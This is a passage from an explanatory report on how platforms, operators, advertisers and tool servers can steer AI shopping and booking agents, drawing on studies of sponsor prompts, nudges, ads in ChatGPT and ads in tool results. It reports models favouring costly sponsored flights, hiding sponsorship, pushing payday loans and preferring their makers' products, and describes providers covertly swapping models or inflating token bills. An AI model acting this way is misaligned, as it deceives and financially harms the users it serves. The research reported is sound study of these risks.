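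The vague instructions probably made the agents easier to influence. When Allouah and colleagues specified a budget, a colour or a brand, the newest models they tested followed the instruction almost perfectly. A platform therefore has less influence over an agent's choice when the user asks for "a blue mousepad under 10 euros" than when the user asks for a good mousepad.

In another respect, ACES understates what a platform can do. Every agent saw all eight products, so none were filtered out beforehand, whereas a real shop picks the first page from hundreds or thousands of listings.

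The exact figures are probably out of date. All three models have successors, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference switched from the bottom row to the top even between its preview version and its official release. The general finding looks more durable, because Wang found strong position effects in newer models. A seller or platform that wanted to exploit these effects would have to measure them again after each model update.

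### More reasoning, different weaknesses

Newer models can spend longer thinking before they act, which might make them harder to steer. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated online grocery shop. It used a larger and a smaller model from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with reasoning either switched off or set to high. Each of 3,600 agents bought one product in each of six categories, for a total of 21,600 choices.

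The experiment used three versions of the shop. Two of them used a nudge, a change in presentation that leaves every option available. One preselected a product by default, and the other used social influence, which appeals to what other people do. The third version left the products unchanged as a control. Halimeh and colleagues adapted the design from an earlier experiment with human shoppers.

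Defaults and social influence both changed what the agents bought. More reasoning weakened the effect of defaults, mainly in the larger models, and strengthened the effect of social influence, mainly in the smaller ones. This may be because a preselected product gives a model nothing to reason about, while other people's choices look like evidence it should consider. Operators that make an agent reason more may therefore make it less susceptible to shop designs that use defaults but more susceptible to those that use social influence.

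### Agents that buy from other agents

Some agents will soon deal with sellers' agents instead of reading product pages. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has begun offering some US firms Business Agents, which answer questions about a company's products.

In November 2025, Microsoft researchers released Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses such as restaurants, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay for one of the offers. Under ideal search conditions, the best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but their performance fell sharply as the market grew. All the models also strongly tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave businesses 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

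The businesses and customers were synthetic, so the size of this effect in a real market is uncertain. If it carries over, a platform that relays the messages could steer an agent by delaying some sellers' replies by a second or two. The ranking would look fair, and only the delivery times would reveal the delay. An agent could protect its user by waiting until a fixed deadline and then comparing all the offers at once, though the purchase would take slightly longer.

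## Orchestration platforms: instructions, defaults and routing

The platform that runs an agent can give it instructions, whereas a seller can only try to persuade it. Developers train models to follow the operator's standing instructions. The platform also decides which tools and partner services are available from the start, and which model or sub-agent (a second agent that handles part of a task) does the work. The user of a booking assistant, for example, normally sees none of these decisions.

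### A sponsor in the instructions

*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents that use tools, shows what a commercial instruction could look like. The instruction names a sponsored company and the outcome the sponsor wants, and promises the agent a "substantial additional performance bonus" for achieving that outcome, but nothing for merely mentioning the sponsor. It also tells the agent that the user has not seen any of this.

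*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how 23 language models handle this kind of conflict. In the first experiment, each model worked as a flight-booking assistant and had to recommend one of two flights. The sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the other. Each customer's job and life circumstances suggested they were either well off or struggling.

In the April 2026 version of the paper, 18 of the 23 models favoured the sponsored flight. Press accounts of this number vary, and Gadget Review's *Study Finds That AI Shopping Agents Are Manipulating Consumers* puts it at 15. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight 83% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended it much less often, and with extended thinking never recommended it to customers who seemed wealthy.

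Most models steered wealthier customers to the expensive flight more often than poorer ones. Gemini 3 Pro recommended it to wealthier customers 57% of the time and never to poorer ones. The gap between the two groups was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. Letting the models reason first raised the average rate for wealthier customers by 17.5 points and had no clear effect on the rate for poorer ones.

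To separate the customer's interests from the company's, Wu and colleagues then varied the customer's wealth and the sponsor's commission directly. They fitted this formula to each model's choices:

**P(sponsored) = σ(α + β × (c(n) − c(s)) / w + γ × r × c(s))**

- *c(s)* and *c(n)* are the prices of the sponsored and the non-sponsored flight.
- *w* is the customer's wealth.
- *r* is the share of the price that the company receives as commission.
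- *α* is the model's tendency to recommend the sponsor regardless of the other terms.
- *β* and *γ* are the weights that the model gives to the customer's money and the company's commission.
- *σ* is a function that turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose the flights cost 900 and 500 euros. The extra 400 euros is 40% of the wealth of someone with 1,000 euros, but only 0.4% for someone with 100,000. The term that protects the customer almost disappears for the second person, which may explain why wealthier customers got worse recommendations.

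Most AI models gave some weight to the customer's money, but they responded less consistently to the commission. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model of human advisers, advice gets worse as the difference between the sellers' commissions grows. Here, many AI models already had a strong tendency to recommend the sponsor, so a higher commission could do little to increase it. An operator could therefore steer recommendations a lot just by mentioning a sponsor, even one that pays little.

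On average, the models still recommended the more expensive sponsored flight 21.4% of the time when the customer could afford only the cheaper one, and 31.5% of the time when the customer could afford neither. With reasoning, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the expensive flight to poorer customers in this situation 93.3% of the time.

### Whom the agent works for

An operator can also influence the model by stating whose interests it should serve. Wu and colleagues tested instructions to act only for the customer, act only for the booking company, or weigh both equally. Many models shifted their behavior as instructed, though often only partly.

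Two of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, did not. They recommended the sponsored flight more often under almost every version, and often did so more than 90% of the time when told to serve only the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended thinking recommended it much less often under all three versions, including the one that favoured the company. An instruction to be loyal can therefore reduce sponsored recommendations from one model and increase them from another, so an operator has to test it on the model it uses.

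*Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026), cited in Li's *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), also varied the party that a shopping agent works for. Its main result, given in the subtitle, is that the assigned role induces sponsorship bias. A reviewer who searched the instructions for paid preferences could easily miss this source of bias, because a role such as "You are the booking company's assistant" names no sponsor and gives no order to mislead anyone.

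### A flight the customer did not ask for

In Wu and colleagues' second experiment, the customer had already chosen a flight from an airline that was not a sponsor and just wanted to book it. The model had information about a more expensive sponsored alternative. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned the alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning did so in about 94% of cases.

An extra option can be useful, so what the model says about it matters more than the interruption. The table shows how often selected models described the sponsored flight more favourably, left out its price, or didn't reveal the sponsorship. The figures cover only answers that mentioned the sponsored flight, from models that reasoned before answering. The first number is for customers who appeared poorer and the second for those who appeared wealthier.

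| Model | More favourable description | Price left out | Sponsorship not revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 93% / 97% | 0% / 0% | 38% / 35% |
| GPT-5.1 | 18% / 43% | 0% / 1% | 84% / 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3% / 34% | 0% / 0% | 74% / 65% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 55% / 77% | 29% / 0% | 61% / 76% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78% / 64% | 90% / 83% | 84% / 86% |

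The newer models rarely hid the price, and Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight from any model. Models hid the sponsorship much more often, at 65% on average. Claude 4.5 Opus never praised the sponsored flight above the one the customer wanted, but it also never revealed why it brought up the sponsored one. A customer who reads "there is also a flight with another airline for 900 euros" can reject the flight on price, but has no reason to suspect that someone paid for the suggestion.

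Another language model, GPT-4o, made these classifications, so individual percentages may be slightly off. Errors that small would not explain differences as large as the one between Grok and Claude.

### Are the models just following orders?

The travel blog View from the Wing objects in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* that the experiments show only that models follow instructions. The researchers told the models about the sponsorship, and the experiments provide no evidence that ChatGPT or Gemini steers its users this way. The blog also points out that the cheapest flight isn't always the best, and that a wealthier traveller may prefer a better airline.

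The first point is correct about deployed products. Wu and colleagues warn that they used only prompts and treated price as the main difference between the options. The point about better airlines is weaker, at least for the second experiment, because the researchers shuffled which airlines were sponsors. A model that was only reporting quality should have described the sponsored flight as better at most half the time, but Grok did so about 95% of the time.

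Obedience also can't explain how often the models recommended payday loans, short-term, high-cost loans that often trap borrowers in debt. A customer in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the models were told to promote a well-known lender when "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit". A model that followed this instruction would rarely have reason to mention the lender, yet nine of the ten models recommended it more than 60% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus did so at most 1% of the time.

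A study assistant with a similar instruction showed a milder version of the problem. Every model tried to solve the student's maths question, and most could do so almost perfectly. Although the student then no longer needed a study service, Grok 4.1 Fast promoted a sponsored one in 47% of its answers, Gemini 3 Pro in 39%, Claude 4.5 Opus in 25% and GPT-5.1 in none. A model may therefore withstand one kind of commercial pressure but not another.

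### Steering with a question

An operator can leave the recommendation alone and influence the questions that come before it. Li describes a choice between two pairs of headphones with scores out of ten:

| | Price | Comfort | Battery life | Another feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones A | 103 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Headphones B | 114 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

Suppose the seller of B is the sponsor. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" The user truthfully answers comfort, and the assistant recommends B. But A is the better choice if this user cares most about a third feature, which the question gave them no chance to mention. Every statement in the conversation is still true, and the recommendation fits the user's answer.

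Li tested this with simulated users in 40 cases. A separate model made the recommendation without knowing who the sponsor was. It chose the sponsored product 40% of the time when the questions were neutral, and 70% when the questioner was explicitly told to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out its rival's. Twelve of the 40 users got a worse product and none got a better one.

A milder instruction, which mentioned that the platform would benefit from one product but asked the model to remain helpful, changed no choices. This seems to contradict Wu and colleagues, whose models responded strongly to a sponsor. But in Li's experiment, only the model that asked the question, the newer GPT-6 Sol, received the instruction. The products also all followed one simple pattern, so the result does not rule out an effect in a real shop.

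Instructions can also change how an agent presents evidence. *The Illusion of Choice* combined planted sources with instructions to reframe them strategically, which reduced decision accuracy by up to 50 percentage points for people and up to 28 for AI agents acting for them. The figures cover both manipulations together, so they don't show the effect of the instructions alone.

### What the developers' rules allow

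The companies that train models publish rules for conflicts between operators and users. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates hard rules from defaults, which users or developers (including the companies this report calls operators) can override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each policy and instruction has an authority level, and that the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. Operators cannot remove the hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions, such as the one against helping a user build a bomb. By default, the model should not mislead its user by lying or by withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding.

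The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude lets operators restrict and adjust what Claude does, but not turn it against its users' basic interests. Claude should share relevant information by default, although an operator's legitimate business reasons can outweigh this. Claude should not use selective framing to create a false impression, even if each statement is true.

Neither set of rules requires an assistant to be neutral. An airline's assistant can recommend that airline's flights, and customers would expect it to. Wu and colleagues' booking assistant is a harder case because customers would reasonably expect it to compare airlines for them.

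GPT-5.1's behaviour falls short of OpenAI's rules in at least two cases. When told to act only for the customer, it recommended the expensive sponsored flight more often, failing both the operator and the user. Its promotion of payday loans is just as hard to defend, because the operator had asked for promotion only where necessary for the user's benefit. The authority levels don't excuse either result, because no higher-level instruction called for it.

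The model's silence about sponsorship is less clear-cut. If honesty is a default, an operator may be able to override part of it. But Wu and colleagues kept their instructions minimal to see what models do by themselves. A model that hides a payment without being clearly told to doesn't meet the default.

Claude 4.5 Opus did well on most of these tests, but its silence about sponsorship is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's rule on false impressions. An operator might have a business reason to keep the size of a commission private, but hiding that the commission is the reason for an unrequested suggestion is much harder to justify.

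The rules keep changing, so a fair judgement has to use the version in force at the time. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an update to the Model Spec on 18 August 2026, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists another on 29 October. The models Wu and colleagues tested also have successors, which may behave better or worse.

OpenAI states in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads don't change ChatGPT's answers. That promise applies to OpenAI's own product and does not bind a travel company that builds its own assistant on an OpenAI model and writes its own instructions.

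### What is switched on from the start

Defaults can steer an agent even when no one instructs it to favour a particular service. Suppose a platform connects every user to Booking.com but leaves users to find and switch on the Portuguese guesthouse service themselves. If 5% of them do, the agent can call that service in at most 5% of requests, however good it is. For every 1,000 requests in which the guesthouse would have been worth 25 euros more to the user than the alternative, users lose at least 23,750 euros.

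The platform may have a good reason for this default. Models choose less accurately from long lists of tools, and a service with few users may be less reliable. But defaults are also valuable enough to sell. According to documents from the US antitrust case, Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Safari, even though users could change the setting. No published study appears to have measured how much default tools change what agents choose on a real platform.

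Some evidence suggests that models have defaults of their own. *The Quiet Bundling* examined which software development kit (SDK, a package of code for using a company's service) coding agents choose when they write software that calls an AI model. When free to choose, Claude used Anthropic's SDK more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex used OpenAI's essentially every time. Each of these choices could bring the agent's maker a new paying customer.

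When the researchers told the agents that the other company's product was better, Codex mostly switched and Claude did not. In another test, agents designing an evaluation system tended to choose their own model as the judge. These preferences resemble self-preferencing, but they could arise without anyone planning them, since a model may have seen more examples of its maker's code in training. Someone who asks an agent to build a travel app will see the same effect on their bill whether or not the preference was planned.

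### Which model does the work

An orchestration platform can send each request to a different model. This is often sensible, because a small model can answer "When is check-in?" as well as a large one for much less money. The user is worse off when the platform also sends difficult requests to the small model.

Suppose the platform receives 1,000 Lisbon requests. The large model costs it 8 cents per request, and the small one costs 1 cent. The large model fails to pick the best hotel on the shortlist 5% of the time, and the small model 15%. Each mistake costs the user 15 euros. The two models do equally well on 700 easy requests, so the small model's extra mistakes all occur in the other 300.

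| Who handles the requests | Platform's cost | Users' losses |
|---|---|---|
| The large model handles everything | €80 | €750 |
| The small model handles the 700 easy requests | €31 | €750 |
| The small model handles everything | €10 | €2,250 |

The first change saves the platform 49 euros and costs users nothing. The second saves it another 21 euros but costs users 1,500 euros. If users knew about the choice, they would pay the extra 7 cents for each difficult request, since it would save them 5 euros on average.

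The risk of losing users should discourage the second change. If a user is worth 400 euros in future profit, losing one cancels the savings from about 5,700 difficult requests. But few users would notice a slightly worse hotel.

How a platform charges also affects its incentives. Under a flat subscription, it keeps whatever it saves on computing, so it gains by using a cheaper model or less reasoning. If it charges for usage, it gains when the agent does more work than necessary, or when it bills for more work than the agent did.

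The same problem exists one level down, where platforms buy access to models through an API (a connection that lets one company's software use another's). *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines providers that covertly serve a different model from the one they charge for. A provider might use a compressed version of the advertised model, switch to a cheaper model for randomly chosen requests, or serve the real one only when it recognises a benchmark test. The platform may then unknowingly mislead its users.

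Substitution is hard to detect because a model's answers vary anyway. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choices more random, can make the advertised model look like a different one. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this by examining whole batches of answers. Legitimate changes in settings shift the entire batch together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that are unusual for the advertised model at every temperature.

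The test used 143,955 answers, including some from 26 honest services that offered one of two open models. It wrongly flagged an honest service at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

A flag from such a test is a reason to investigate, not proof of substitution. At those rates, if 50 out of 1,000 providers were substituting models, the test would catch about 35 of them and could also flag up to 66 of the 950 honest ones. An auditor also needs a copy of the advertised model to calculate how unusual an answer is. Outsiders can get copies of open models such as Qwen and Gemma, but not of Claude or GPT. The test also needs a batch of answers, and a user who asks for one hotel recommendation has only one.

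### Bills that the customer cannot check

Most model providers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. The same text can be split into tokens in several valid ways, and only the provider knows which one the model produced. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the answer "Tangier, Morocco". If the model produced it as four tokens, a dishonest provider could split "Morocco" into three pieces and bill for six, a 50% increase for identical text.

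*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) found that making providers explain how their models generate text would not solve this. Finding the most profitable lie would become very hard, but a provider could still find one that overcharged users significantly without raising suspicion. The paper proposes charging by the character, since "Tangier, Morocco" has 16 characters however the provider divides it.

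That works only for text the customer can see. Models that reason before answering can produce thousands of tokens that the provider hides, partly to protect its technology, so the customer has no characters to count. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent methods for auditing token bills. In the most permissive setting, a provider could inflate its hidden reasoning count by an average of 1,469% without being caught, which would turn a $100 bill into one of about $1,569. Even when the customer could read all the reasoning, the provider could overstate the count by 50.85%.

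The auditing methods failed because they relied on evidence supplied by the provider. Hoque and colleagues recommend evidence that the provider doesn't control, such as secure hardware's records of what ran, cryptographic proofs of the computation, or results from a third party that reruns the request.

These studies show what a dishonest provider could do, not that any provider has done it. Agents make the problem more serious. Someone who asks a chatbot one question may notice an unusually high charge, but an agent that compares hotels can call models dozens of times, and the user has little idea what the total should be. A fixed price per completed task would remove the reward for inflated counts, but it would also give the platform a stronger reason to use the cheapest model that can produce a plausible answer.

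## Sponsored placement in assistants and in tool results

A company that runs an assistant can charge advertisers as well as users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called advertising a last resort in 2024, but in January 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that the company planned to put ads in ChatGPT. Tests began in the United States on 9 February. By the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), the ads ran in over 40 countries and brought in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

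The ads appear below ChatGPT's answers for adults on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. OpenAI doesn't show them in accounts it believes belong to people under 18, or near topics such as health and politics. Free users can switch the ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

### How ChatGPT picks an ad

If the Lisbon user has a free account, an ad may appear below the answer. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide for advertisers, explains how OpenAI chooses the ad. Each advertiser supplies an ad, a landing page, a maximum bid and "context hints", which describe the conversations the ad would suit. OpenAI's system estimates how relevant each ad is to the current conversation, then holds a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction".

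The system can also use signals from the rest of the user's ChatGPT activity, depending on the country and the user's settings. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes ads that draw on the current conversation but not on past chats or memories. This description can be true only where personalisation is off.

OpenAI does not publish its exact formula. In the standard version of such an auction, an ad's score is its bid multiplied by its relevance, and the highest score wins. These numbers are invented:

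| Advertiser | Maximum bid per click | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel chain | $6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Lisbon guesthouse | $4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

The guesthouse wins with the lower bid. It pays $3.33 per click (3.0 / 0.9), the smallest amount that would have matched the chain's score.

This pricing rule encourages advertisers to bid what a click is worth to them. If a click is worth $4 to the guesthouse, a bid of $3.50 would win at the same $3.33 price, so the lower bid saves nothing. A bid of $3.20 would score only 2.88 and lose a click the guesthouse could have bought at a profit.

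Low relevance means the chain must bid more to win, but any bid above $7.20 would be enough. A hotel with a large profit margin can afford that more easily, just as hotel B could afford a higher commission in the earlier example. The score also does not measure how good the room is for the user. If relevance means the chance of a click, the score is the most that OpenAI could expect to earn by showing the ad once.

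MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* reports a small test in which several advertisers share one placement. With a shared placement, the Lisbon user might see both the chain and the guesthouse, though one would still have to be listed first.

### The promise that ads leave answers alone

OpenAI has said since the start that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that every ad is labeled and visually separate from the answer. An outside audit cited in *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) also found that the ads appeared below the response, apart from the generated text.

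An auditor can easily check where an ad appears on the screen. It is much harder to check whether advertising has changed the answer above it, because that requires comparing answers to the same request with and without advertising. The option to switch ads off could supply part of this comparison. If two free accounts used the same model, one with ads and one without, and received systematically different hotel advice, that would be evidence against the promise that ads don't influence answers. Identical advice would rule out an effect of individual ads, but not a change in training that made the model favor advertisers in its answers to all users.

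OpenAI reported in March that its ads pilot had no impact on its measures of consumer trust. This is good evidence that people tolerate the ads but weak evidence about whether the ads influence answers, since users don't lose trust over something they don't notice.

An ad below an answer can influence the user, but not the model, which has already written the answer. Also, if the user lets an agent choose and book a room, nobody may read the ad. Advertisers who want to reach users who delegate therefore have a reason to seek placement in what the agent reads before it chooses.

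### When the ad is an agent

In September 2026, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents with selected advertisers in the United States. A user who clicks on an ad can start a labelled conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors, explain what they need, ask questions and follow a link to the advertiser's website (Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*). OpenAI says this conversation is separate from the user's original one and from ChatGPT's independent answers.

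A Sponsored Agent is more honest than the booking assistant in Wu and colleagues' experiments, because the user knows from the start that a business sponsors it. But a conversation gives an advertiser more ways to persuade than a headline and a picture do. A hotel chain's agent could ask whether the user would prefer a river view or a free breakfast, and never ask about noise. Li's headphones experiment showed how such a question can lead to a worse choice without any false statement. The user can see from the label who sponsors the agent, but not which questions it left out.

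In October, OpenAI added another format, picture ads (OpenAI, *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). They appear while ChatGPT is generating an image, according to Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026). The ads are labeled and kept separate from the image the user asked for.

### What other assistants allow

Qiu and Mei recorded the published positions of the other large assistants in May 2026:

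| Product | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below and, in some countries, inside the overview, drawn from advertisers' existing campaigns |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, chosen using the whole conversation, with an "ad voice" that explains the connection |
| Meta AI | Shopping help in the chat, with no disclosed paid placement there; Meta may use the conversations to personalise ads on its other services |
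| Perplexity | Users can buy products in the chat; advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | No ads beside conversations, no advertiser influence on answers, no unrequested product placements |

Google and Microsoft both integrate ads more closely into answers than a plain box below the text would. Google puts ads inside AI Overviews, where they interrupt the text, and Microsoft's Copilot uses an "ad voice" to explain why an ad fits the conversation. That explanation may help users see why the ad appeared, but it can also make the ad feel like part of the advice.

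These positions can change. OpenAI moved towards advertising after its chief executive had spoken against it. Perplexity once sold sponsored follow-up questions, which let advertisers pay to influence what users asked next, but has reportedly phased them out.

Anthropic's commitment is the strictest in the table. It covers what Anthropic and its advertisers could do to Claude's answers, but it can't prevent a tool's owner from putting an ad into the results that Claude reads.

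### What the ads pay for

The main argument for advertising is that it pays for access for people who would otherwise have a worse assistant or none. Altman made this case in a post quoted by Search Engine Journal, saying that many people want to use a lot of AI without paying for it. OpenAI says ads help keep ChatGPT free for more than a billion weekly users. Many of them presumably could not afford $20 a month.

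So far the ads bring in about a dollar per user per year, or a billion dollars spread over a billion users. OpenAI aims for $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). With 1.2 billion weekly users, $100 billion would be about $83 per user per year, and even with 3 billion users it would be $33. A company can earn a dollar per user from a discreet box below the answer, but earning 33 times as much will probably take more ads, more expensive ones or more effective ones, and each of these makes it harder to keep ads separate from answers.

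Ads can also make up for a bad shortlist. For example, an ad below the answer could show the guesthouse that Booking.com doesn't list. If each click costs $3.33 and one in ten leads to a booking, the guesthouse would pay about $33 per booking. A commission of 12% to 25% on a 150-euro room is in the same range, at 18 to 37.50 euros.

Small sellers could not advertise in ChatGPT at first because the earliest ads required a minimum commitment of $200,000, according to Search Engine Journal. In May, OpenAI opened a self-service system and let advertisers pay per click (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). By August, small and medium-sized businesses made up a material share of its ad business.

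Some early results support the idea that ads help people discover sellers. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) relays a finding by WorkMagic, a measurement firm, that ads produced a statistically significant rise in sales for the wellness brand Dose, with 67% of the extra purchases coming from new customers. OpenAI is also working with measurement firms on experiments that compare geographic areas. These experiments estimate commercial influence almost exactly as Qiu and Mei define it, but for the advertiser's benefit. An advertiser may learn that an ad changed what people bought, but users get no matching measure of whether they ended up with a better product.

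Part of the objection to this bargain is that it falls on people who can't pay for a subscription. Plus and Pro reduce this conflict by removing ads, but people who can't pay for them must choose between ads and fewer messages. They may also have the most to lose from a bad purchase.

### Putting payment inside the answer

ChatGPT shows ads in a space separate from its answers. Economists and computer scientists have designed auctions in which advertisers pay to influence the generated text. Qiu and Mei found no company that had disclosed using such an auction for its answers as of May 2026, but these auctions could be the next step.

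**An auction over tokens** works at the level of single words or parts of words. Duetting and colleagues proposed in 2024 that each advertiser bring its own language model, which assigns probabilities to the next token. The auction combines these probabilities and gives more weight to higher bids. Suppose the answer so far reads "For a quiet night, try". The hotel chain's model gives the chain's name a probability of 80%, and the guesthouse's model gives it 10%. With bids of 6 and 4 and a simple weighted average, the chain's name gets

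**(6 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.1) / 10 = 52%**

The calculation repeats for every token. No sentence in the finished answer belongs to one advertiser, so there is no obvious place for an ad label.

**An auction over retrieved passages** links payment to text more clearly. In a 2024 design by Hajiaghayi and colleagues, the system retrieves an ad for each segment of the answer, such as a paragraph, and the model writes that segment with that ad as input, so the segment could at least be labeled. An ad's chance of retrieval depends on its bid and relevance. If the chance is proportional to their product, the guesthouse, with its score of 3.6, gets a given paragraph 55% of the time and the chain gets it 45%.

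Dubey and colleagues, also writing in 2024, describe **an auction over summaries**, in which advertisers bid for placement in a single text that a model writes from several ads. One label can cover the whole summary if everything in it is advertising, but the label becomes misleading when the system mixes the summary with independent advice.

These designs aim to give the space to the bidders who value it most and to make honest bidding worthwhile, both goals taken from earlier auction theory. They can include relevance or text quality as a constraint. But a reader would still need to know how the answer would have looked without the payments, and a blended answer doesn't show that.

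### Four tiers of influence

An advertiser may not even need the answer to name its product. Qiu and Mei sort commercial influence into four tiers, from what a reader can see to what almost nobody can trace:

| Tier | What changes | Lisbon example | How an auditor could look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Product advertising | Which product the answer names | The answer recommends one particular hotel | Search the answer for the product |
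| 2. Content framing | Which category or story the answer emphasises | The answer stresses the advantages of chain hotels | Compare it with an answer written without the intervention |
| 3. Behavioural redirection | What the user or agent does next | The assistant offers to check one booking site | Trace which later actions the suggestion caused |
| 4. Preference shaping | What the user comes to want | Months of answers treat hotel brands as a sign of quality | Follow users over a long period |

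The mathematics of the second tier shows how a hotel can gain without a mention. Let X be the kind of accommodation that the answer focuses on. The chance that the user ends up with hotel x is then

**P(x | u, c) = sum over X of P(x | X, u, c) × P(X | u, c)**

Suppose half of all answers focus on chain hotels and half on guesthouses. Users pick hotel x 40% of the time after reading about chain hotels and never after reading about guesthouses, so they pick it 20% of the time overall (0.4 × 0.5). If the chains' trade association pays for a framing that makes 80% of answers focus on chain hotels, that share rises to 32% (0.4 × 0.8). An auditor who checks only whether the answers describe hotel x fairly will not detect the increase.

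Good evidence shows that this kind of framing works, though most of it comes from outside advertising. Qiu and Mei cite a preregistered experiment by Tohidi and colleagues (2025) in which articles written by a language model changed readers' attitudes to policies through selective emphasis, without any change in factual accuracy. Content can influence models as well as readers. Nestaas and colleagues showed in 2024 that manipulated web pages made Bing's assistant 2.5 times as likely to recommend a particular camera. That system is now old, and the specific weakness may no longer exist.

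The fourth tier has the least support. Conversations with language models have shifted political opinions and durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, but Qiu and Mei found little direct evidence of a company using an assistant to change what its customers want. An agent's long-term memory would make this kind of influence easier, because the user might mistake a saved note such as "prefers well-known hotel brands" for their own preference.

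Qiu and Mei order the tiers by how hard the influence is to observe, which is different from how much damage it does. Tool choice, a third-tier influence, can exclude a hotel completely, while months of subtle praise might change nothing. The higher tiers are also harder to sell. An advertiser can pay for a click on a named hotel, but nobody has worked out how to auction a change in someone's taste. The closest method is the survey that television advertisers use to see whether a campaign improved their brand's image.

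### Whether readers notice

Research suggests that many people do not reliably recognise ads inside an assistant's answer, which makes it harder to discount them. According to Qiu and Mei, Brian Tang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *Toolflation*) found in 2025 that 49% of users failed to detect ads in a chatbot's answers. Pouryousef and colleagues report that users in that work often missed the ads even when the answer carried a disclosure.

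The chatbot in that experiment ran on models that are now several generations old. Newer models write more smoothly, which would tend to make ads harder to spot, but users have also had more time to become suspicious. A 2026 study by Salvi and colleagues found that persuasion by a language model nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored products. People can also rate answers with ads woven into them as at least as helpful as ad-free answers, so a company would not learn from customer ratings that its ads had started to mislead.

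Software may detect ads better than people do. In 2024, Schmidt and colleagues trained small language models to detect ads in generated text and reported high precision (few false alarms) and high recall (few missed ads). A browser or an agent could run such a detector for its user. But because the detector would look for inserted advertising text, it could miss a fair-sounding paragraph about the merits of chain hotels, which contains none.

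### Ads that arrive in tool results

A person at least gets the chance to notice an ad in an answer. An ad in a tool result reaches the model first. Suppose the Lisbon user's agent calls a small hotel search server that earns money from advertising:

1. The server owner adds a paid hotel to the search results, or adds a code to an ordinary hotel's link so that a booking earns a commission. Such a link is an affiliate link.
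2. The server returns the results, and the assistant's software puts them into the model's context.
3. The model reads the hotels, picks one and writes an answer.
4. The user clicks on the link, which may pass through the server owner's website on its way to the hotel.

In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues tried to measure how common this is. They searched ad networks' documentation, software package registries, internet certificate logs, 41 directories of MCP servers, and configuration files on GitHub, and found 332,130 remote server addresses. Of these, 101,363 responded without a login and listed what they offered.

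They then called tools on these servers with suitable questions. To avoid causing harm or charging advertisers, they used only tools that appeared to be read-only and never clicked an ad link. Language models checked the candidates against a written definition of an ad.

Ads were rare. Signs of advertising appeared on 579 of the open addresses, or 0.57%. The evidence was in the server's own descriptions on 495 of them and in actual results on 226, and 142 had both. Among 122,656 packages that people can install and run on their own computers, 52 served ads.

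The industry that wants to sell such ads is much more developed than the market for them. Pouryousef and colleagues confirmed 173 ad networks that target AI agents or chat products, of which 107 serve only chat apps and similar software. Only ten servers' descriptions named any of the 173 networks. The owners of about half of the 226 servers that returned ads had inserted the ads themselves. The source of the ads on most of the other servers was unclear.

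Most of the owners' ads were affiliate links, and only nine servers had owner-inserted items marked as sponsored. An affiliate link does not have to change which hotels the agent sees, because an owner could rank every hotel honestly and then add commission codes to all the links. But the owner would earn more from some hotels than from others, and so would be tempted, as a booking site is, to rank those hotels higher.

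The ads often depended on the agent's query. Pouryousef and colleagues sent repeated queries to 171 tools and measured the overlap between the ads in two responses, from 0 for entirely different sets to 1 for identical ones. Repeating a query gave an overlap of 0.94. Changing only the intent, such as from a general question to a wish to buy, reduced the overlap by 0.40. Changing the topic reduced it by 0.42 on average, but the effect varied widely between tools. A new topic made no difference to the ads for 45% of the tools and replaced them almost entirely for 29%.

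### How much the census missed

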